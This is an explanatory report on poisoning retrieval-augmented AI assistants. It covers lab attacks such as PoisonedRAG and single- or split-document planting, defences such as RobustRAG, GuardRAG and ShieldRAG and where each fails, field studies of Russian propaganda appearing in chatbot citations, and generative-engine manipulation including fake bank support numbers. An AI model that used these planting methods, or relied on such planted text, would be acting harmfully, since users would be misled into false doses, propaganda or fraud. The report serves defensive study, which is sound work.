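### Getting retrieved and getting believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. First, the retriever has to rank it among the top *k* passages for the target question, so a page ranked sixth has no effect if the model reads only five. Second, the text has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers test this by checking whether the model gives that answer when the planted text is the only passage in its prompt.

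The size of the collection gives little protection against planted text. Suppose the fictional hospital's assistant reads five passages per question, and the best five for the nurse's question about melovadine doses score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. A planted passage that scores 5.5 takes fifth place. If the hospital then adds a million canteen menus and staff rotas, the planted passage still comes fifth, because none of the new files scores above 5. Only more documents about melovadine doses would make it harder for a planted passage to reach the top five. Being false doesn't lower the passage's rank either.

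### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the collection already held 2,681,468 texts, so the five for any one question made up about two in every million. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The attacker did not need to read the collection or send test questions to the retriever or the model. Five other methods that the researchers tried for comparison each succeeded on fewer than 70% of the questions.

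In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on newer models that read five passages per question. They used 100 questions from each of three sets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and MS-MARCO, which has web-search questions. The table shows how often undefended systems gave the attacker's answer.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
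|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 98% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91% | 97% | 82% |

Poisoned documents led the models to wrong answers even on questions they could answer correctly without retrieval. GPT-4o answered 90% of the Natural Questions items correctly without any documents, but only 5% with retrieval from the poisoned collection. Developers want a model to rely on retrieved text over its memory, and that same reliance lets a planted text override a fact the model had right.

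### A single document

Five planted texts can fill all five places in the prompt, so later researchers tested attacks that used only one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed one text per question. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models and limited the document in their own attack to 100 words. Their attacker knew the question, the correct answer and the false answer to promote, but nothing about the rest of the system. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack in each case.

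| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 49% | 48% |

Stronger models resisted better on average. Depending on the attack, the average success rate was 55% to 84% against the four cheaper models and 43% to 65% against the four stronger ones. But GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-4o. Different attacks also worked best on different models, so a developer who tests a system against one attack learns little about how it would handle the others.

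These rates may be somewhat too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. A response that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would count as a successful attack, and more capable models probably respond that way more often.

In two small models, honest passages did little to dilute the effect of a single false one. The false answer still appeared more than 80% of the time when the models read 20 passages, and the planted passage's position in the prompt made little difference.

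### A claim spread over several documents

An attacker can also divide a false claim among documents that each look harmless. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) planted five such documents per question and tested 108 combinations of question set, retriever, number of passages, databases and model. They estimated the average effect of each choice on the attack's success.

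When the system retrieved five passages instead of two, the attack's success rate rose by about 8 percentage points because more planted documents reached the prompt together. Adding a second, clean database lowered the rate by about 8 points. Poisoning that database too raised the rate by 11 points from the lower level, leaving the system slightly worse off than with one database. The second database was a copy of the first, so the benefit came from more clean passages competing with the planted ones, not from new evidence.

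Checking documents one at a time would probably miss this attack. Pereira and colleagues scored how openly each planted document pushed the false claim, and most of the text scored as normal. They devised the score themselves and did not ask human reviewers to look for the planted documents.

### How realistic the experiments are

The attackers in these studies know in advance which question the user will ask. Real attackers can sometimes predict this too, since anyone can guess that nurses will ask about a drug's maximum dose. They also don't seem to need the exact wording. When Zhurekbay and colleagues had software rephrase each question before the search, one attack's success on GPT-5.2 fell from 69% to 55%, but another's rose from 92% to 98%. Attacks on questions that nobody has specified in advance are harder to study, and defences against them are rare. Xu and colleagues found that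 31 of 64 published attacks aimed at unknown future questions or records, but only 2 of 56 defences covered that case.

A more generous assumption is that the planted document always gets into the collection. The researchers put it there themselves. On the web, a search engine would have to index the page, and at the hospital somebody would need permission to upload the file. If only one planted page in ten got in, an attack with a 76% success rate would work 7.6% of the time. But an attacker who can publish pages cheaply can keep trying.

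Some experiments also make retrieval too easy. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question. But its Natural Questions collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. The result is some evidence of how persuasive the planted documents were, but very little evidence of whether a retriever would find them among millions of others.

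Lu and colleagues tested only small models, and GPT-5.5 was the newest model in Zhurekbay and colleagues' study. The systems in these experiments read one fixed set of passages, whereas a web-search agent may run several queries. Further searches could find pages that contradict the planted page, or give the planted page more chances to appear.

### Outvoting the planted passages

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. In one version, software counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes its final response from the most frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. Another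 version combines the groups' probabilities for each next word. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far any one group can shift the result.

The principle is easiest to see with a simple majority vote in which each passage forms its own group. Suppose the hospital's assistant retrieves ten passages about melovadine, and the planted ones give a false limit of 5,000 mg:

| Planted passages | Honest passages that give 3,000 mg | Honest passages that give no limit | Result |
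|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3,000 mg wins, 6 to 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 5,000 mg wins, 6 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5,000 mg wins, 4 to 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | Tie |

Four planted passages can't outvote the other six if those six all give the right answer, whatever the attacker writes. An attacker who plants six always wins. Larger groups are easier to corrupt. If the assistant puts the ten passages into five pairs, four planted passages can corrupt four of the five answers if each lands in a different pair.

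For a real system, the guarantee applies one question at a time. Xiang and colleagues certify an answer if no text the attacker could write would make it wrong, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack. Answers to 38% of the questions had this guarantee, and an attack might have changed the other 33%. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly, but none of its answers had the guarantee. Most of these tests allowed one bad passage among ten, which the researchers consider realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control many of the top results.

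PRA-RAG, the work of Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), compares combinations of passages instead of handling each one alone. From eight passages, it forms all 56 possible sets of three and represents each set as a vector. It then looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the sets, takes the set at its centre, and passes on a weighted average of those three passages' vectors. The method requires that sets without a planted passage be in the majority. With *K* passages, *b* of them planted, and sets of size *n*, the condition is:

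C(*K* − *b*, *n*) > ½ · C(*K*, *n*)

Here C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* passages from *K*. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 sets of three are clean, which is enough. With two, only 20 are clean, and the condition fails. With ten passages, a simple vote could withstand four planted ones, but sets of three still tolerate only one, because two would leave just 56 of the 120 sets clean.

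PRA-RAG also guarantees less than a correct answer. It limits the angle by which planted text can shift the averaged vector. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under the *PoisonedRAG* attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is enough to allow a considerable change in meaning. PRA-RAG performed much better in tests than this limit suggests. It cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 1%, and its accuracy without an attack was 60%, compared with 61% for an undefended system. Tan and colleagues also found it over four times as fast as RobustRAG.

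### When the majority is wrong

Both methods need enough honest passages that address the question. Xiang and colleagues note that if useful honest passages don't outnumber malicious ones, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. The last row of the voting table is close to the hospital's situation, because only the 2026 formulary gives the 3,000 mg limit. One planted file can tie the vote, and two can win it. If the planted file gave the old limit of 4,000 mg, one would be enough to win, because the forgotten 2019 formulary gives the same limit. The same problem arises on the web with data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages.

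A vote also counts each passage separately, even when the same person or company wrote several of them. If melovadine's manufacturer wrote six of the ten pages a search returns, its view would win 6 to 4, even if the other four came from independent researchers. Splitting one document into several passages could have a similar effect.

Wei and colleagues measured how RobustRAG performs as planted documents make up a larger share of its input. Their system used Llama-3.1-8B with five passages for each HotpotQA question. The planted documents came from a mixture of three attacks.

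| Planted documents per question | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 64% | 43% |
| 4 | 78% | 73% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% |

RobustRAG helped most with two or three planted documents and hardly at all with four or five. On Natural Questions it made little difference however many documents were planted. In the same study, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded against RobustRAG 71% to 95% of the time. When Zhurekbay and colleagues planted only one document, RobustRAG kept every attack's success rate between 3% and 44%. These results are consistent with RobustRAG's guarantee, which covers only a limited number of planted passages.

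In Wei and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA from 81% to 43% when nobody was attacking. This is probably because the questions require facts from several documents, and a model that sees passages in isolation can't combine them. Tan and colleagues found no such loss with Mistral-7B, so the effect seems to depend on the setup.

### Detecting planted passages

Two defences from late 2026 are designed to recognise planted text rather than outvote it. GuardRAG (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of planted passages to resemble one another. In 896 of 900 cases, passages planted for the same question were closer in meaning to each other than to the genuine ones. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, sorts the rest into clusters and deletes the most suspicious cluster of three or more passages.

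ShieldRAG, Wei and colleagues' own system, searches twice. After the first search, it discards passages that share unusually few or many words with the question, then drafts an answer from each remaining passage. It then runs a new search for each draft answer, excluding the documents that produced the drafts. The model removes unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines the rest with its own memory.

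The table first shows results for the *PoisonedRAG* attack on GPT-4o across the three question sets. It then shows tests on HotpotQA, using small Llama models, in which the attacker adapted to the defence.

| | GuardRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0% to 8% | 0% to 2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 84% to 88% | 82% to 97% |
| Attack success before and after adapting | 6%, then 23% | 20%, then 27% |
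| Accuracy after the attacker adapts | 64% | 51% |
| Extra cost | No extra model calls | 4.6 to 4.9 times the running time |

The two columns are not directly comparable. Without any defence, five planted texts misled GPT-4o on 23% to 40% of questions in GuardRAG's tests but on 88% to 98% in ShieldRAG's. This is probably partly because GPT-4o read ten passages in GuardRAG's tests, so planted texts could fill only half of what it read, but only five in ShieldRAG's. GuardRAG's adaptive attackers could test passages against the defence and keep the ones most likely to escape, while ShieldRAG's knew only how the word filter worked. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who could see the final answers or target the second search, so the 27% may understate what a determined attacker could do.

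GuardRAG can miss small attacks because it never deletes a group of fewer than three passages. A single planted document gets through unless it happens to fall into a larger cluster. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few planted passages may leave too weak a pattern to detect. This is a serious limitation because one document is often enough to change an answer.

ShieldRAG scored high partly because GPT-4o could answer 82% to 94% of the test questions with no documents, so its memory was a good check on false passages. Removing the memory step from a system using Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on Natural Questions with five planted documents from 77% to 68% and raised attack success from 5% to 14%. But many organisations use retrieval because the model doesn't know the answer. A model that has never seen a hospital's real dosing limit can't use its memory to reject a false one. Memory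 is equally unhelpful when the false claim is about something that could have changed since training.

Without an attack, ShieldRAG mostly improved accuracy. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 82% to 94%, though one smaller model lost four points on MS-MARCO. GuardRAG kept 90% accuracy on an ordinary clean collection. When Jiao and colleagues added honest passages that paraphrased one another, GuardRAG deleted 36% of the honest material, and accuracy fell to 72%.

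That result points to a difficulty for all of these methods. RobustRAG treats agreement between passages as a sign of truth, while GuardRAG treats close agreement as a sign of an attack. Either can be right, because five hospitals that publish the same dosing limit produce much the same pattern as one person who plants five pages, and the text alone may not distinguish them. Knowing who wrote each page would help, but the experiments gave the defences only the text. Research has also concentrated on what happens after planted text is in the collection. Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks that mainly work by planting material there, but only 4 defences that mainly protect the collection, for example by checking where its documents come from.

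## Who influences what AI assistants retrieve from the open web?

Governments, companies and campaigners publish material that AI assistants may retrieve, and some of them write it for that purpose. Assistants cite propaganda, and they do so often when people ask political questions in Russian. But the evidence that assistants find propaganda through ordinary searches is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has successfully manipulated what they find. Laboratory attacks have high success rates, but these don't show that manipulation works on the web, where a planted page must first reach the search results.

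### The Pravda network

The best-known accusation of manipulation came in March 2025 from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network of websites 33% of the time. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It consists of about 150 sites that only copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

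Sadeghi and Blachez argued that the network was aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that they "can actually change worldwide AI". The tactic, which researchers call LLM grooming, is to flood the web with propaganda articles in the hope that language models will learn from them in training or retrieve them later.

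In addition to the 33% figure, The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 48% of answers debunked the false claim and 18% were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published by the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much smaller problem. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Whether a chatbot cited Pravda depended heavily on the question:

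| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that journalists have debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

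Most of the Pravda citations and most of the false answers came from different chatbots. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, while Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Visible citations to the Pravda network therefore can't explain most of the false answers.

Alyukov and colleagues blamed NewsGuard's higher figure on obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and complained that NewsGuard had not published its full list. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a combative blog post, adds that NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that its prompts were written so that a chatbot only had to agree with a falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked the chatbots for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. They also tested fewer chatbots, so wording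 may not explain the whole difference between 5% and 33%.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages, explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. Whoever writes about such a subject dominates the search results. The idea comes from research on search engines but applies to any assistant that searches the web, because a retriever returns the best matches available even when all of them are bad.

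False news stories create such voids almost automatically, because journalists seldom report that something did not happen. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state-aligned sites reported that Russia had captured it. Mainstream outlets published nothing about a capture because, according to the report, none had taken place. The researchers asked a model from the French company Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye and got a different answer each time. Some answers presented the capture as fact, including a plain yes that cited the Russian Ministry of Defense, while at least one said there was no evidence for it.

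Both sides of the dispute over Pravda blame data voids. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, blamed them in a commentary titled *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because the network copies everything, including stories that Western media cover well. A campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

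That argument is weaker than it looks, because copying takes little effort and a network that republishes everything will fill whatever voids open without having to predict them. Its lack of focus is therefore weak evidence of its purpose.

Researchers can test the void explanation, however. If assistants cite propaganda because they can find nothing better, they should cite it mainly on subjects with little reliable coverage.

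### Election questions in Latvia

The largest field study, *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), found nearly the opposite. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies studied the Latvian parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Over ten weeks before and after the vote, they asked four AI assistants 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English and collected 18,263 responses. The questions covered how the election worked, the parties and candidates, history, minority rights and security.

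The researchers recorded how often a response cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), a summary by an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, also gives the figures for state-owned sources alone:

| Language of the question | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Cited a source owned by one |
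|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Russian-language responses cited these sources more often than Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions. The first column depends partly on the researchers' judgment. They included the most frequently cited source, the Latvia-based Russian-language news site bb.lv, because they considered that it follows Kremlin narratives. Leaving it out would lower the totals, but the narrower count shows an even larger gap between Russian and Latvian responses.

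The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. Assistants relied far more on openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry, state foundations and the news agency Sputnik. Hostile citations did not become more common before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attributed the pattern mainly to how assistants retrieve pages, not to coordinated interference. The steady rate is evidence against a last-minute campaign but doesn't rule out a slower one, and the researchers connect Latvia's Russian-language media to decades of Russian effort to influence Russian speakers abroad. A government may have funded much of the available Russian-language material without manipulating the search.

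The assistants also cited very different sources from the same web. Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of its Russian-language responses and Claude in 41.4%, compared with 20% for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI's search. When the researchers counted only state-owned sources, the highest rate was nearly ten times the lowest. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik's Latvian service and the state news agency RIA Novosti. Propastop thinks Anthropic may have changed its search system or filters, which would mean that one company's adjustment changed what Latvian voters saw more visibly than the Pravda network did.

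These rates measure exposure to sources, not false answers. Most of the responses the researchers could check were accurate. Claude, for example, described Latvia's electoral system correctly but cited Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian official sites carry the same information. Only 5.4% of the responses that cited the most common hostile state media outlets identified them as hostile state media. Hostile-state sources were most frequent in responses about history, language policy and minority rights. They appeared in up to 80% of responses to the question of whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, where the choice of source can easily affect the answer.

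### Other languages and earlier tests

A companion study of Sweden's 2026 election helps to separate the effect of scarce reliable coverage from the effect of available propaganda. Across 13,476 responses in five languages, assistants cited hostile-state sources in 20.9% of Russian responses, 0.1% of Swedish ones, and less than 1% each of Arabic and Somali ones. Few reliable pages about Swedish politics presumably exist in Somali, so a shortage of good coverage is not enough by itself to fill an answer with propaganda. Somebody must also have published propaganda in that language. Otherwise, the assistant may fall back on Swedish or English pages.

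The Swedish result may also resolve an apparent contradiction with earlier work. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the responses cited sources linked to the Russian state. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, reports that language made little difference in that test, while the topic mattered a great deal. But ISD did not test Russian, the one language that stood out in Latvia and Sweden.

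Rankings of assistants are less stable than the language gap. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a tiny test that put four questions to five chatbots, found that Gemini relied on propaganda the least and Grok the most. By 2026, Gemini was the worst of the four assistants in Latvia.

A model's resistance to propaganda does not predict what it will cite. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark that tested 60 models on 75 questions. Anthropic's Claude models took the top places. A Claude model also marked the answers, although human experts had checked its marking. According to gentic.news, the benchmark ran without web search. A model can therefore recognise a propaganda claim when it answers from memory and still retrieve a Russian state page when it searches.

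### Searching where reliable news is missing

GDI instead looked for data voids first and built questions around them, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream outlets barely covered. It then put the questions to two models with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

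The "repeated" category includes answers that treated a claim with caution. One of Claude's answers about Volnoye attributed the claim of its capture to Russia's Ministry of Defense and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Many readers would consider that a good answer. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that comes to about 20% for Claude (0.70 × 0.28) and 34% for Mistral (0.71 × 0.48). These figures are still worrying, but they are much lower than the roughly 70% of answers that repeated a claim.

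GDI also tried removing 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in only 1 with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other sites may have copied the same claims, or the wording of the question may have encouraged Claude to agree. Either would limit how much a developer could achieve by blocking sites.

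The test also showed that studies that count cited links could miss propaganda that reached an assistant's answer. Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, tested claims from a single propaganda operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded it in 2021, and both the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). One claim was that Ukraine puts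 dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

About 52% of the responses rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 16.6% either endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI objected that its model in the test, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers. The test may therefore be a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users see now.

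*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that models cited the operation's material through 437 different links because many sites had repeated it. A model or reader that counts those links as independent sources would mistake one source's claims for wide agreement. This is a practical problem for voting defences such as RobustRAG.

The evidence that the operation designed its pages for AI is weaker. Miller reports that 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin replies that a common website plug-in adds this setting automatically, and that Demos's own website uses it. The blog also objects that the study never tested whether models had retrieved the claims or remembered them from training. The links show that models retrieved pages in at least some cases, but not that retrieval shaped the answers.

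### How the questions shape the results

The headline figures from these studies differ so much partly because each counted something different:

| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims that the Pravda network had spread | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
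| Miller and colleagues | Claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions asked in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source, even for a true statement | 34.6% |

The first and last rows are almost equal, but only by coincidence. An assistant that always answered truthfully and always cited Sputnik would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the last.

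These figures don't measure an ordinary user's chance of receiving propaganda, because nobody knows how often people ask such questions. Suppose that 1 in every 100 questions about the war falls into a data void. If an assistant repeats a contested claim in 70% of those cases and in 1% of the others, the overall rate is 0.7% + 0.99%, or about 1.7%. So the same assistant could look alarming in GDI's test and reassuring in a test of typical questions. A small overall rate can still matter during a war or an election, when a false story may lead thousands of people to ask the same question on the same day.

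What people would use instead of a chatbot also matters. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Someone who moves from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less propaganda, despite the failures in the other studies.

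### Do data voids matter?

The studies seem to conflict over which topics are most affected. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links almost entirely on obscure claims, and GDI found high rates of repetition on subjects with no mainstream coverage. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics.

Distinguishing false claims from citations resolves part of the conflict. In a void, where a topic has little coverage, the only available pages may be false, so the answer is likely to be false too. On a well-documented topic, an assistant may cite a Russian ministry for a fact that many other pages also contain. Better coverage would help in the first case, but in the second, good coverage already exists and the assistant did not cite it.

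Language may explain some of the rest. A subject can be well documented in Latvian but have few independent pages in Russian, so an assistant that searches in the user's language would find fewer independent sources for a Russian speaker than for a Latvian speaker. Researchers could test this by counting the reliable pages in each language before questioning the assistants. If Russian answers still relied on state media where independent Russian pages were plentiful, the ranking would be at fault. The example of Russia's election commission suggests that ranking is at least part of the problem, since an assistant can translate a Latvian official page if it retrieves one.

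### Evidence of intent

Good evidence shows that governments are trying to influence AI assistants, but little of it indicates whether they succeed. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian documents with a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the origins of the war and about NATO. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites a Bloomberg report on another leak, in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to manipulate AI sources. Such documents deserve some caution because Russian propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues note.

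Russia isn't the only state involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published a hundred "reports", totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. *The Guardian* described the purpose as priming chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The speed of publication suggests that few people were expected to read the reports, but we can't infer from it how often chatbots retrieved them.

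### Products and phone numbers

Generative engine optimisation is the business of getting content into AI answers, much as search engine optimisation tries to raise a page in Google's rankings. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field and cites a projection that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. Much of this work is ordinary marketing. For example, a hotel that puts its opening dates in plain text makes itself easier to retrieve, which helps its guests.

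The same techniques can promote a product that doesn't exist. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) reports on a demonstration by China Central Television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible technical features. Software wrote more than ten fake articles about it, and within days two AI models ranked it highly. An invented product is an extreme data void, since no honest reviewer has tested it. This single demonstration shows that the techniques can work, but not how often they fail. Displacing an established product with thousands of genuine reviews would probably be harder.

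Manipulators can use existing websites as well as new ones. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that GEO also involves editing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Search engines already index these sites, so a comment added to a popular discussion can benefit from that page's existing search ranking, which a new page would have to build. If an assistant retrieves the discussion for many related questions, one comment could affect all the answers, even if its writer didn't know what people would ask. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that researchers influenced AI answers by manipulating public web content.

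Fraudsters can make money directly from this weakness by planting false contact details. Suppose one posts a false support number for a bank on a dozen forums and business directories. The bank may publish the real number on only one page of its own, so the false number can easily appear more often. An assistant that repeats the false number may cite a page that contains it, and the citation will pass any test of whether the source supports the answer. The customer then calls the fraudster, who can ask for passwords or card details. The customer's best protection is to look up the number on the bank's own website or on the back of a card.

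### What assistants can't or don't read

AI assistants can end up with a poor selection of sources even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Many news organisations tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, because AI summaries reduce clicks to their sites and they earn nothing from readers who never visit. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) warns that AI is disrupting the economic conditions that sustain the media, and that this affects which outlets remain visible. Propagandists and advertisers have the opposite incentive, because they want assistants to copy their text and don't need to be paid for it.

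Websites that block an AI assistant's crawler can change the balance of evidence it retrieves, even if nobody publishes anything new. Suppose ten web pages discuss whether the fictional painkiller melovadine is safe, one from each of eight independent medical journals and two from the manufacturer. If six of the journals block the crawler, the manufacturer's share of the available pages rises from 20% to 50%. The assistant could summarise the four remaining pages faithfully and still give a distorted picture of the evidence.

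When a publisher blocks a crawler, the effect depends on what that crawler is for. A newspaper can often block the one that gathers training data and still appear in answers that use live search. Licensing deals can restore access, but usually only for the company that pays. Two assistants may give different answers because only one has a contract with a publisher, and their users would have no easy way to tell.

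AI companies can also decline to retrieve a source. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked chatbots for material from these outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided it. Gemini and Mistral's assistant resisted at first but provided it after repeated requests, while Meta AI refused. The researchers asked for the material by name, so this was not a case of planted text reaching an unsuspecting user. Meta AI's refusal suggests that the other companies could also have excluded the two outlets.

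Domestic politics is a harder case, because no sanctions list covers lawful partisan media. Robinson, in *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, says that when people asked AI models about a recent attack on a US candidate, the models cited local websites run by right-wing think tanks four times as often as local news. Robinson is a political opponent of those groups and gives the figure second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Robinson plausibly attributes the pattern to campaigners having written pages that used the same words as voters' questions, which their opponents had not done. Robinson advises those opponents to publish clear, searchable answers that use the same wording as the attack.

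## Can a model, or a record of origin, tell which sources to trust?

A retriever ranks pages by how well they match a question, so something else has to judge whether they are trustworthy. The model could read them critically, or software could check a record of where each one came from. Models respond to a publisher's name and to some warnings, but repetition and impressive statistics easily sway them. Records of origin are more dependable, but a valid record shows only who issued a document, not whether its contents are true.

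### What convinced models in 2024

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", asked for an answer, and recorded which paragraph the answer agreed with. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the answer agreed with it.

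The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral, which people tend to find reassuring, either made no difference to the win rate or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line saying that the text was about the question, although the line contained no evidence. There is some reason to ignore references, since anyone can add them to a page, but relevance is just as easy to fake and is an even weaker sign of accuracy.

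These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, did not see the pages' web addresses or dates, so they had little chance to consider who had published a page or when.

### Publishers, authors and dates

Newer tests do show models the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They measured how far the model's answer moved when they added a source to each table:

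preference = P(*A* | tables with sources) − P(*A* | tables alone)

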